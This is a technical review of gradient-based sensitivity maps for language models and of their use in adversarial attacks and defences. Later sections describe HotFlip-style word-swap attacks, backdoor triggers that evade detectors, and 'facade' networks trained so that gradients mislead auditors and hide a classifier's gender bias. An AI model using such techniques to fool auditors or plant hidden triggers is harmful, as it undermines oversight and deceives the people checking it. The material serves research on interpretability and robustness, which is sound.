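Large language models add another difficulty because most of the path lies far from any text they were trained on. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues followed the derivatives along the path for a sentence in which "Columbia" led Llama 3.2 to predict the word "liberal". Near the zero baseline, at α of about 0.01, the derivatives were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to attend to the earliest tokens regardless of what they are. These large derivatives dominated the average, so the finished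 map obscured "Columbia". Further along the path, words such as "and" often scored highest. The plain gradient norm had highlighted "Columbia" with about a twentieth of the computation. The example covers only one sentence, but the cause isn't specific to it, since every path from zero begins in the same unfamiliar region.

Some models have a mask embedding that serves as a better baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked tokens at any position, so its mask embedding is a learned representation of missing information. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, don't get this training. According to the same paper, they are also not trained to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information.

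The choice of path also matters when words interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The straight line attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller coordinate all along the path. Changing one variable at a time from its baseline value to its input value, and averaging over both orders, gives each variable ½. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike, but they say that which of these two answers is preferable is somewhat subjective. In the toy classifier, all paths give the same result because S is a sum of terms that each contain one coordinate.

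### Averaging over noise

The derivatives of a neural network can change sharply between nearby inputs, so a map computed at one input may contain details that disappear after a tiny shift. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes a map for each, and averages the maps. It was designed for images, where averaging produced visibly sharper maps. The explanation that noisy maps come from noisy gradients is a conjecture, and *SmoothGrad* says it needs further evidence.

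Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an input can give a different sensitivity from averaging their norms. For example, if x moves from 0 to 1 in one noisy copy of "fine film" and to −1 in another, the gradients for the first word are (0, 1) and (4, 1). Their average is (2, 1), with a norm of 2.236, the same as at the clean input. But their norms are 1 and 4.123, which average 2.562. *BayesGrad* (2018) averages the norms in its account of SmoothGrad. If the gradients at nearby points pointed in opposite directions, averaging them would give a value close to 0, while averaging the norms would still show a sensitive word. Averaging the gradients therefore suits a search for one direction that works across a neighbourhood, while averaging the norms suits a search for sensitivity in any direction nearby.

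Neither version fixes faults in the map it starts from. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* points out that averaged gradient times input still changes when we shift the coordinates. The user also has to choose the amount of noise and the number of copies, and each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

### Deleting and masking words

Removing a word and running the model again shows more directly what the word contributes. This needs no derivatives, so it also works when only the model's outputs are available. Deleting the word also shortens the text and shifts the later words to new positions, which can itself change the output, so most methods replace the word with a neutral token or vector instead.

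Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start with the score that a reward model gives to a step of reasoning. A token's score is that output for the full text minus the output when the token's embedding is replaced by that of a padding token. They prefer the padding token to an artificial vector because the token appears in the model's training data. In Qwen-based models, for example, it also marks the boundaries between documents. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* disagrees, and says that padding is as unfamiliar to a model as zeros. Which view is right probably depends on how each model was trained.

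Computing exact scores takes one extra forward pass per token. Wu and colleagues avoid these passes by using the first-order estimate g · (e − e₀), where e is the token's embedding, g is the gradient with respect to e, and e₀ is the embedding of the padding token. One backward pass gives the estimates for all tokens. When e₀ = 0, the estimate equals gradient times input.

The first-order estimate can be poor when the two embeddings are far apart. Replacing "fine" with the average embedding, (0.66, −0.58), raises S from −0.9 to −0.596, so the exact score is −0.304. The first-order estimate ignores the −x² term and gives −0.74. Integrated gradients also gave −0.304, but it matches the exact score only because the words in the toy classifier don't interact. In a transformer, removing one of two words that convey the same information may leave the output unchanged, making each word appear unimportant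 on its own.

The same replacement can be made at a later layer. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) considers setting a token's hidden state to zero and measuring the change in the answer's log-probability. Zeroing the state at every layer at once could disrupt the computation too much, so the method treats each layer separately. It again uses the product of gradient and activation, which can be computed for every combination of token and layer with a single backward pass.

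Masking measures the effect of a large, specific change, while the gradient norm measures the worst effect that a tiny change can have. A word can score high on one and low on the other, as "fine" does with a zero baseline, so a disagreement between the two maps isn't evidence that either was computed incorrectly.

### What one number per token leaves out

A gradient norm of 2.236 shows that the classifier is sensitive at "fine", but not in which direction. The row there is (2, 1), but (−2, −1) and (1, 2) have the same norm. With a step of length 0.5, the estimated change in S is 1.118 along (2, 1), 0.894 along (1, 2), 0 along (−1, 2) and −1.118 along (−2, −1). An attacker therefore needs the whole row, as does a developer who wants to know whether a particular shift, such as replacing "fine" with another word, is dangerous.

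*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser score still, giving one number to a whole input. It compares the input's distances to neighbouring inputs at the model's first and last layers. If γ is the ratio of the last-layer distance to the first-layer distance, the score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over the neighbours. The score is 2 when distances stay the same and 8.125 when they either double or halve. Such a score can identify fragile inputs in a dataset, but not which word makes an input fragile.

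When a model has several outputs, all the derivatives for a token form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per embedding coordinate. Suppose the classifier also had an output T for how formal the review is, with derivatives −0.5 and 1 at "fine". The Jacobian for "fine" would then have the rows (2, 1) and (−0.5, 1).

The usual Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here √(4 + 1 + 0.25 + 1) = 2.5. It summarises sensitivity over all the outputs. With a single output, it is the same as the gradient norm, even if a paper presents the two as separate methods.

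A singular value decomposition recovers the directions. It finds a set of perpendicular directions in embedding space, the right singular vectors, and a factor for each, the singular value, by which a small step in that direction is stretched on its way to the outputs. For the Jacobian above, the result is:

| Direction | Singular value | Effect of a step of 0.5 (first order) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.894, 0.447) | 2.236 | S rises by 1.118, T is unchanged |
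| (−0.447, 0.894) | 1.118 | T rises by 0.559, S is unchanged |

The squares of the two singular values add up to the square of the Jacobian norm (2.236² + 1.118² = 2.5²). In this example, each direction affects only one output because the rows of the Jacobian are perpendicular. Normally, each direction changes several outputs.

Keeping only the first few singular vectors loses little information if the singular values fall off quickly, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds extremely low rank in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, but it uses a modified Jacobian that treats the network's nonlinear factors as constants. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes 768 ordinary Jacobians for each of four models and fits power laws to their singular values, which means a few strong directions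 are followed by a long tail of weak ones. But these Jacobians run from the middle layer to the last, so they don't directly describe sensitivity at the embeddings.

People rarely compute the full Jacobian J, mainly because it takes too much computation. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues define the outputs as the coordinates of the model's final hidden state, so computing J takes one backward pass per coordinate. They instead choose one direction v in the output space and compute vᵀJ for all tokens in a single backward pass. A gradient map of one output is the special case where v selects that output.

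### A measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the coordinates

Rescaling the embedding table can change the gradient norm without changing any text's score, as the tenfold rescaling in the example showed. Norms are therefore hard to compare between models, or between text and other kinds of input.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, propose a measure without this problem, called first-order local influence, or FI. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced it for neural networks in general. Instead of measuring the size of a perturbation by its length, FI measures it by how much it changes the model's output distribution. For a small perturbation r, the squared size is rᵀGr, where G is the Fisher information matrix, the same matrix that virtual adversarial perturbations use. FI is the largest possible ratio of the squared change in a chosen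 function f to this squared size. Dai and colleagues take f to be the negative log-probability of the predicted answer. If G has an inverse, the result is

FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the perturbation.

Scaling a coordinate does not change FI. With a single coordinate, FI is the squared derivative of f divided by G. If we multiply the coordinate by 10, the derivative falls to a tenth of its value, and both its square and G fall to a hundredth, so the ratio stays the same. Dai and colleagues state the result for every smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including rotations. The gradient norm does change under scaling, because it has no G to offset the smaller derivative. *mFI-PSO* (2020), which applies the measure to images, draws the same contrast with the Jacobian norm.

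In language models, G usually has no inverse, because its rank is at most K − 1 for K possible answers, while a token may have thousands of coordinates. For "fine", G is 0.206 times the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), whose determinant is 0. A step along (−1, 2) changes neither label's probability, so its size under G is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

A singular value decomposition deals with this as follows:

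1. Build a matrix B with one column per answer. Each column is the gradient of that answer's log-probability, multiplied by the square root of its probability, so that G = BBᵀ.
2. Decompose B and keep only the nonzero singular values Λ and the matching directions V in embedding space. Then G = VΛ²Vᵀ.
3. Replace the original coordinates ω with ν = ΛVᵀω. In these coordinates G is the identity matrix, so FI is just the squared length of the gradient.
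4. Written in the original coordinates, this is FI = ∇fᵀ VΛ⁻²Vᵀ ∇f.

Step 2 discards the directions that leave every answer's probability unchanged to first order. This loses no first-order information about f, because f depends on only one of these probabilities.

For "fine", V is the single direction (0.894, 0.447), Λ² is 1.028, and ∇f has length 0.646 along V, so FI is 0.646²/1.028, or about 0.41. For "film", Λ² is 0.0103 and ∇f has length 0.0646, so FI is again about 0.41. FI therefore doesn't distinguish between the two words, although a small step at "fine" changes the score ten times as much as an equal step at "film".

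The formula gives the same result beyond this example. If changing a token's embedding can move the K answers' probabilities in all K − 1 independent ways, that token's FI equals (1 − P)/P, where P is the probability of the predicted answer. A multiple-choice question with four answers has only three such ways. An embedding with thousands of coordinates will normally cover them all, and FI is then the same for every token.

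Single coordinates can still differ in FI when there are three or more answers, and Dai and colleagues use FI on text to choose which coordinates of a prompt's first token to attack. But even then, FI measures a coordinate's effect on the predicted answer relative to its effect on the whole distribution, so a coordinate with almost no effect can score as high as one with a large effect. FI can't distinguish the two because it doesn't depend on scale, and rescaling can turn a weak coordinate into a strong one. When a budget fixes the length of the perturbation, the gradient norm remains the better measure.

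### Choosing the output to differentiate

All these methods need a specific output to differentiate. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class, which *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses for BERT and RoBERTa. For generative models such as Llama and Qwen, the paper has the model answer with a single label token, such as "0" or "1", and differentiates that token's logit.

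Logits and probabilities can give different maps. The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. If perturbing an input token raises every logit by the same amount, the target's logit goes up but no probability changes. A map of the target's logit would therefore mark the perturbed token as sensitive, unlike a map of its log-probability. The log-odds S between two labels avoids this problem because it is already a difference of logits.

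When a model writes a longer answer, the simplest approach is to compute a separate map for each generated token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a system translating English into German. Their maps formed a grid in which "und" depended mostly on "and", and "Morgen" mostly on "morning". For an answer of several hundred tokens, such a grid is too large to inspect.

*GBC* computes a single map by differentiating the product of the probabilities of all the generated tokens. The gradient of this product is the product itself times the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities. Multiplying by the product doesn't change the ranking of the input tokens, but the product becomes tiny for long answers. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a product of about 10⁻⁶, so values from answers of different lengths aren't comparable. Differentiating the sum of the log-probabilities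 instead avoids this problem.

Summing the gradients before taking a norm also lets effects cancel. If shifting an input token makes one generated token more likely and another less likely by the same amount, the two gradients may add up to zero, and the map shows no sensitivity. Dai and colleagues instead compute FI for each generated token and average the values, which can't cancel because FI is never negative. They average either over a fixed number of tokens or with weights that shrink for later ones.

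Sometimes no single token is the right target, because many continuations are acceptable. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues illustrate this with a translation of Dante. The model gave "world" a high probability as the translation of "mondo", but for a longer phrase it spread its probability over several wordings. A map for one of them would show what influences an arbitrary choice. The gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which covers the whole distribution, is 0 at the clean input. Liu and colleagues therefore find the direction in the model's final hidden state along which a small change alters the distribution most, and map the sensitivity of the state along that direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and the top ten directions for about 65%. Each additional direction requires another backward pass.

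Each of these maps is computed by differentiating with the generated text held fixed. In actual use, a perturbation that changes the third token of an answer also changes the text from which the model predicts the fourth. The gradient does not capture this effect because the switch from one token to another is discontinuous.

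## What sensitivity maps reveal and where they mislead

A high value on a sensitivity map implies that a small change at that word or coordinate will move the output further than an equal change elsewhere. Researchers have tested this by perturbing the highest-ranked places and counting the errors. They have also tested whether maps highlight words that an attack has altered, and whether people find a model's failures faster with a map. Several of these experiments lack a control that would show how much the map contributed.

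### Perturbing the coordinates that a map ranks highest

Dai and colleagues tested their measure, FI, on Pythia, a family of open language models, with questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions. They ranked the coordinates of the first token's embedding by a plain saliency map, by the Jacobian norm and by FI. A gradient-based attack then perturbed only the top 0.1% of the coordinates. Pythia embeddings have 512 coordinates in the 70M model and 2,048 in the 1B model, so 0.1% amounts to one or two coordinates. The results are accuracies after the attack, and a lower value means that the ranking found more damaging coordinates:

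| Model | Subject | Saliency map | Jacobian norm | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Business | 0.002 | 0.113 | 0.110 |
| | Geography | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| | Culture | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.155 |
| | Law | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M | Business | 0.225 | 0.146 | 0.15 |
| | Geography | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| | Culture | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.195 |
| | Law | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.163 |
| Pythia-410M | Business | 0.284 | 0.279 | 0.273 |
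| | Geography | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.22 |
| | Culture | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Law | 0.278 | 0.265 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-1B | Business | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.270 |
| | Geography | 0.272 | 0.264 | 0.261 |
| | Culture | 0.21 | 0.201 | 0.195 |
| | Law | 0.243 | 0.241 | 0.236 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that FI consistently outperforms the other two methods, particularly in the smaller models. FI does have the lowest accuracy in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but all three exceptions are in the two smallest models. On Pythia-70M, the saliency map lowered accuracy more than FI did on business and culture questions, and its average accuracy over the four subjects is also lower (0.067, against 0.101 for FI). Dai and colleagues take the saliency map's accuracy of 0.002 as a sign that the method is unstable, but the table treats lower accuracy as better, which makes this its best result.

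FI always comes first on the two larger models, though by small margins. On Pythia-1B, it beats the next-best ranking by 0.003 to 0.006. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.014. Comparing the methods on the same questions removes some of this noise, but the table has no error bars, so we can't tell how much.

A bigger problem is that guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, and most values for the two larger models are close to that. The table doesn't show the accuracy without a perturbation, so these models may have been guessing before the attack. If they were, accuracy can't measure the attack at all, because the attack targets whatever answer the model predicts, right or wrong. Suppose a guessing model is right 25% of the time and the attack always makes it switch to one of the other three options at random. All its correct answers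 become wrong, but a third of its wrong answers become right, and the accuracy is 25% again. Counting how many answers changed would avoid this problem. (As printed, the attack minimises the negative log-probability of the predicted answer, which would make the model more certain of it. This is presumably a slip.)

The table also has no column for randomly chosen coordinates. Dai and colleagues do include such a control when they test FI on a model's weights. Zeroing the 1% of weights with the highest FI could push a Qwen2 model's accuracy below chance, while zeroing a random 5% made little difference.

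Dai and colleagues' image experiment is more informative than their text experiment because it includes the unperturbed accuracy. They masked ten patches of each image and asked Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, questions about the image. On questions about actions, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.78 when they chose the patches using the saliency map, to 0.66 using the Jacobian norm and to 0.32 using FI. Masking the patches chosen using FI lowered accuracy the most in four of the five categories. However, masking a patch is a large change, and in the example they show, FI is highest around the objects that the question is about. Masking such patches may remove evidence that the model needs, which would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly stable model.

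### Finding words that an attack has altered

An attack on text leaves a record of the words it changed, so we can check whether a map finds them. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use maps this way to detect attacked texts. They ran three existing attacks on film reviews, business reviews and news articles, against the classifiers RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Two of the attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace whole words. The third, DeepWordBug, changes characters. The detection method has three steps:

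1. Rank the words of a text by importance. The most successful version adds up the gradient norms of each word's tokens, using the loss for the predicted class.
2. Replace each of the 20 highest-ranked words in turn with a mask token and measure how far the average of the model's final-layer vectors moves. The distance is 1 minus the cosine between the old average and the new one.
3. Give the importance scores and the distances, in word order, to a small neural network trained to tell attacked texts from ordinary ones.

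Masking a word moved the average vector about 1.89 times as far in attacked texts as in ordinary ones. The ratio was 1.93 for words selected by gradient and 1.88 for words selected at random, so it is not evidence that the gradient map works. It suggests that attacked texts are less stable as a whole, so that masking almost any word has a larger effect. Tuck and Verma also attribute the instability to the texts rather than to any ranking, and they link it to the theory that adversarial examples lie close to a decision boundary, where small changes have large effects.

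They also claim that the altered words are more sensitive to masking than naturally important words. The published averages can't confirm this, because they mix altered and unaltered words. In short texts, random selection would also find many of the altered words. For example, 20 random picks from a 40-word text include half of them on average.

The gradient ranking locates altered words better than chance. On business reviews classified by RoBERTa, it put more than 80% of the altered words in the top 20 when the attack had changed between one and six words. A ranking based on attention, the weights with which a transformer combines tokens, deteriorated sharply beyond six changes and found fewer than 40% of the altered words in the most heavily changed texts. This is compatible with the nearly equal ratios, because masking any word can show that a text is unstable, while finding the altered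 words requires a ranking that responds to them.

The choice of ranking also affects detection. Averaging the published accuracies over the three datasets and two classifiers gives:

| Attack | Random words | Attention ranking | Gradient ranking | Rival detector (loss sharpness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71.0% | 72.5% | 83.2% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 85.4% | 92.9% | 84.9% |

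Tuck and Verma claim an accuracy of more than 85%. The gradient version averages 88.5% overall, but five of the six results against BERT-Attack are below 85%, and the lowest is 75.5%.

The gradient version beats random choice by 11 percentage points on average, but some of that gain may not come from masking the right words. The random version gives every chosen word the same importance score, so its detector also lacks the gradient norms, which could be informative on their own. In the toy classifier, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of S multiplied by the probability of the wrong label. This probability is 0.29 for "fine film", close to 0.5 near the decision boundary and close to 0 where the classifier is confident. If an attack stops as soon as the label flips, its output tends to lie near the boundary and have large gradients everywhere. A detector could then recognise the attack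 from the size of the gradients, even if the map highlighted the wrong words. Using gradients to choose the words but withholding the scores from the detector would separate the two effects.

Tuck and Verma compare the quality of the rankings directly with detection accuracy and find a rank correlation of 0.655 for BERT-Attack and 0.517 for TextFooler, but −0.103 for DeepWordBug. On film reviews attacked by DeepWordBug, even random masking detected attacks with about 93% accuracy, so finding the altered words hardly mattered. This may be because a misspelt word breaks into several unusual tokens, which could disturb the representation of the whole text.

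A sensitivity map can also locate altered words because of how attacks choose them. TextFooler and DeepWordBug rank words by importance to decide which to change, so a map that finds important words will tend to find altered ones, even if the alteration itself doesn't affect the map. Comparing each word's rank before and after the attack would show how much the alteration contributes.

The detector needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples of attacks. It also works less well on some unfamiliar attacks. When trained on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on that attack and 0.649 on BERT-Attack. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the nine other tests where the dataset, attack or classifier differed from the one used in training, the score was between 0.827 and 0.915. None of the three attacks was designed to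 evade the detector, and the experiments include only attacks that succeeded.

In ordinary use, attacks would also be much rarer than in the training data, where half the texts were attacked. If the detector classified 88.5% of both attacked and unattacked texts correctly, and one text in a hundred were attacked, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

### Detecting backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare word, appears in the input. If one word decides the label regardless of the rest of the input, a sensitivity map should have a single high peak at that word. *Unmasking Backdoors* uses the gradient norm to look for triggers. *Trigger Where It Hurts* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2025) describes two other detectors. ONION looks for words that make a text less predictable to a language model, and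 RAP perturbs the input and measures how stable the output is.

Backdoors can produce the opposite of the pattern that Tuck and Verma found. If the trigger fixes the label, the other words no longer matter, so the output may be unusually stable when we change them. A detector that treats only instability as suspicious could miss such an input. The sensitivity map may also have no peak at the trigger if the trigger is a grammatical structure or writing style, because no single word is then responsible. According to Zhao and colleagues, many defences struggle with such subtle triggers. They also report a correlation of 0.83 between explainability scores and the success of backdoor attacks, so the same maps can help attackers.

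### Helping people find failures

A sensitivity map can guide people who search for failures by hand. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built for this in 2022. Redwood trained a classifier to recognise story continuations in which a character gets injured. Contractors then tried to write passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored below 0.05.

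The tool highlighted in yellow the tokens with the largest gradient norms. When a contractor clicked on a token, it also listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered the classifier's score. The average times to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
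| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Contractors were about 1.5 times as fast with the tool on the original classifier and 1.7 times as fast on the retrained one. They also found the task significantly more frustrating without the tool.

These times don't show whether the map helped, because contractors got the highlighting and the list of replacements together. Redwood Research's later post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, confirms that the team did not analyse individual features such as the highlighting. The list could account for the whole improvement, since it ranks replacements by the classifier's actual score and a contractor could click on any token to see how far the score would fall. The post's best example of what the tool can do also points to the list. After about 40 minutes and several passes of swapping words for their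 best replacements, a team member found a passage with an extremely obvious injury that the classifier classed as safe.

Redwood Research also says that the tone of its original announcement was too positive and that the classifier was not robust. Most of the failures contractors found were borderline, with indirect or ambiguous injuries, so the measured times mostly reflect how quickly people find borderline failures. The team guesses that the tool would save more time on obvious failures, but did not measure this.

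Other evidence on whether maps help people is mixed. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, cite two studies in which explanations of text models helped people and one in which explanations of a model that answers questions about images helped only a little.

### Texts that shrink to nonsense

Low values on a map can mislead as well as high ones. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied the words that maps rank lowest. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the word with the lowest gradient-times-input value, recomputes the map for the shortened text, and repeats while the prediction stays the same. One would expect the remaining words to justify the prediction.

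Usually only one or two words remained, and they made little sense. For example, a question-answering model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer to the single word "did" with a confidence of 0.91. Human scores on reading-comprehension questions fell from 81 to 32 when people saw only the reduced versions, and their accuracy on questions about images fell from 76% to 41%. When people had to choose between a reduced text and one with words deleted at random, they chose each about half the time.

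Feng and colleagues blame the model more than the map. In one example, the map ranks "Broncos" lowest among the words in a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Without this word, nobody can tell which team the question means, but the model gives the same answer with almost unchanged confidence. The map correctly showed that the model hardly used the word. Models rarely learn to be uncertain about meaningless text because their training data contains none.

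This defence works less well for later steps, because deleting a word can change the map completely. In another example, deleting the least important word turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important one. Deleting a word can also make an unimportant one essential, if the two carried the same information. A low value therefore means only that changing that word alone has little effect, and changing several low-ranked words together may still have a large one.

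Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem by training the models further to give uncertain answers to reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same, but input reduction stopped earlier, leaving reading-comprehension questions with an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3. On the other two tasks, the average rose less, from 1.5 to 2.2 words and from 2.3 to 2.9. All these models predate BERT, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models, but the limitation of one-word-at-a-time maps applies to any model in which words interact.

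### Maps that barely depend on the model

A sanity check tests whether a map depends on the model it is supposed to describe. One version replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map stays the same, it can't show what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which saliency maps failed simple checks of this general kind.

In the toy example, gradient times input fails the check at "fine" because that word scores 0 whatever coefficients we use in the formula for S. The gradient norm passes because its value at "fine" comes from the coefficients 2 and 1. But passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it ranks the words correctly.

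### Gradients built to mislead

A developer can also manipulate the gradients, for example to hide a bias from an auditor. This is possible because a function can have steep slopes at particular points even if its values barely vary. Suppose we add the term 0.01 × sin(1000(u + 1)) to S in the toy classifier, with the angle in radians. The term changes S by at most 0.01, so hardly any prediction changes. But at "film", where u = −1, its derivative is 10. This raises the gradient norm of "film" from 0.224 to 10.2, far above the 2.236 for "fine".

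An attack that relies on this gradient also fails. Without the extra term, one gradient step with a shared budget of 0.5 raises S to about 0.03 and flips the label. With the term, the step uses most of the budget on "film" and leaves S at about −0.57. The classifier looks more robust, although the original perturbation still flips the label.

Wang and colleagues did something similar to BERT classifiers. They trained a small second network, the facade, to give nearly uniform predictions but to have large gradients at chosen tokens. They then merged it with the original model by placing the two sets of weights side by side and adding the outputs. The merged model made the same predictions as the original in 99% of cases on sentiment analysis and in 98% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The maps changed drastically. When the facade targeted the first word of a review,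 that word ranked highest in the following share of reviews:

| Map | Original model | Merged model | Merged model, after first shrinking the original's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Integrated gradients resisted the simple merger, probably because they measure differences in the output, which a tiny ripple can't change much. In the toy example with a zero baseline, the exact score of "film" falls only from 0.1 to 0.092. Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the method gives identical scores to any two models with identical outputs on all inputs. But plain gradients have this property too, because identical functions have identical derivatives. Integrated gradients can still be manipulated, as the last column shows. When the developers first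 trained the original model to have small gradients, the facade determined the top-ranked word in almost half the reviews.

To show what this could hide, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data that made it rely heavily on gender. In the original model, gradient times input gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" about 15% more weight than the average token. After the merger, it gave them 56% less. Integrated gradients still showed the pronouns' influence. The merger also misled HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. With a facade that targeted the first word, about as many reviews needed two replacements as had needed one before the merger.

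Only someone who controls the weights can make a model's gradients misleading, so a developer examining an unmodified model has little reason to worry about this, but an outside auditor does. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, including ones that only query the model, since misleading gradients can't affect those. Other researchers have made query-based methods give misleading results by different means, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether a single model could make every method misleading at once.

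### Flat gradients in a breakable model

Gradients can become uninformative even when nobody intends to deceive. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by a constant T, called the temperature, changes the probabilities but not which label has the highest probability. With T = 0.05 in the toy classifier, the score S for "fine film" becomes −0.9/0.05 = −18, and the probability of "unfavourable" falls from 29% to about 0.0000015%. The gradient norm of the loss at "fine" falls from 0.65 to about 0.0000007. A map of the loss would show almost no sensitivity, but the same shift of length 0.488 still reaches the decision boundary, because S/T is 0 exactly where S is 0.

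The gradient of the log-odds, by contrast, is 20 times as large as before. The log-odds map therefore makes the classifier look 20 times as sensitive, while the other map makes it look almost a million times less sensitive. Neither change reflects a real difference in how easily the label flips. The ranking of the two words does not change in either map.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much this matters for text attacks. They took a DeBERTa classifier of film reviews and changed only its temperature to make it overconfident. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 89% either way, but its accuracy under attack rose sharply:

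| Attack | Original confidence | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% |

Every possible text gets the same label in both columns, so the adversarial examples still exist and the attacks fail to find them. Even an attack that doesn't compute gradients, but tries out replacements and measures the probabilities, gets almost no signal if every probability is close to 100%. Making the model extremely underconfident raised its accuracy under attack much less, for instance only to 21.0% under TextFooler.

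Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found that a training method meant to improve robustness gave a classifier an average confidence of 99.97%. They traced this to a step that normalises gradients during training. The classifier kept 66.7% accuracy under DeepWordBug, about as much as the model with the altered temperature.

An evaluator can remove much of the illusion by adjusting the temperature before running the attack. Raina and colleagues report that even simple calibration, which brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, largely eliminated the apparent gains, and that choosing the temperature to help the attack eliminated them almost entirely. Differentiating the log-odds keeps a sensitivity map out of the flat region, but the map's values still depend on the temperature. To compare two classifiers, one can divide the log-odds by their gradient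 norm. This cancels the temperature and gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary (0.402 for "fine").

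## Directions that point at real words

For "fine", the most damaging small shift points along (2, 1), but no word lies in that direction. Someone who can only edit the text needs to know which real word would raise S. A quick way to estimate how much a candidate word would change S is to take the inner product of the input gradient with the vector from the current word to the candidate. Some methods use this product to choose a replacement word, and others use it to steer an embedding perturbation towards words that a person can read. The product describes how S changes close to the current word, so the estimate can be inaccurate for the many candidates that are far from it.

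### Scoring every swap at once

Replacing token a with token b shifts the vector at that position by e(b) − e(a), where e(a) and e(b) are the two embeddings. If g is the input gradient at that position, the first-order estimate of the change in the loss is

g · (e(b) − e(a))

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this form to pick the replacements that would most impair a model trained on the altered text. If b is the padding token, the formula gives the negative of the estimate that Wu and colleagues use for masking a word.

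*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) derives the same quantity from one-hot vectors. Replacing a with b changes the one-hot vector by −1 in a's entry and +1 in b's entry, so the estimate is the derivative for b's entry minus the derivative for a's entry. By the chain rule, the derivative for any token's entry is g · e, the dot product of the gradient and that token's embedding, so the two forms agree.

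Computing the estimate for every position and every token in the vocabulary gives a table of swap scores. For "fine film" and the score S, it is:

| Word to replace | fine | okay | dull | plot | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 5.5 | −5 |
| film | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

For a ten-token input to Llama 3.1 405B, the table has 1.28 million entries, and testing each swap directly would take one forward pass per entry. Computing the table takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication of the ten gradients by the embedding matrix. That multiplication involves about 21 billion products, roughly half a percent of the 4 trillion in a single forward pass.

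### HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four subjects. The method computes the table for characters and makes the replacement, or flip, with the highest estimate. To combine several flips, it recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the ten most promising sequences of flips. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for an article about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

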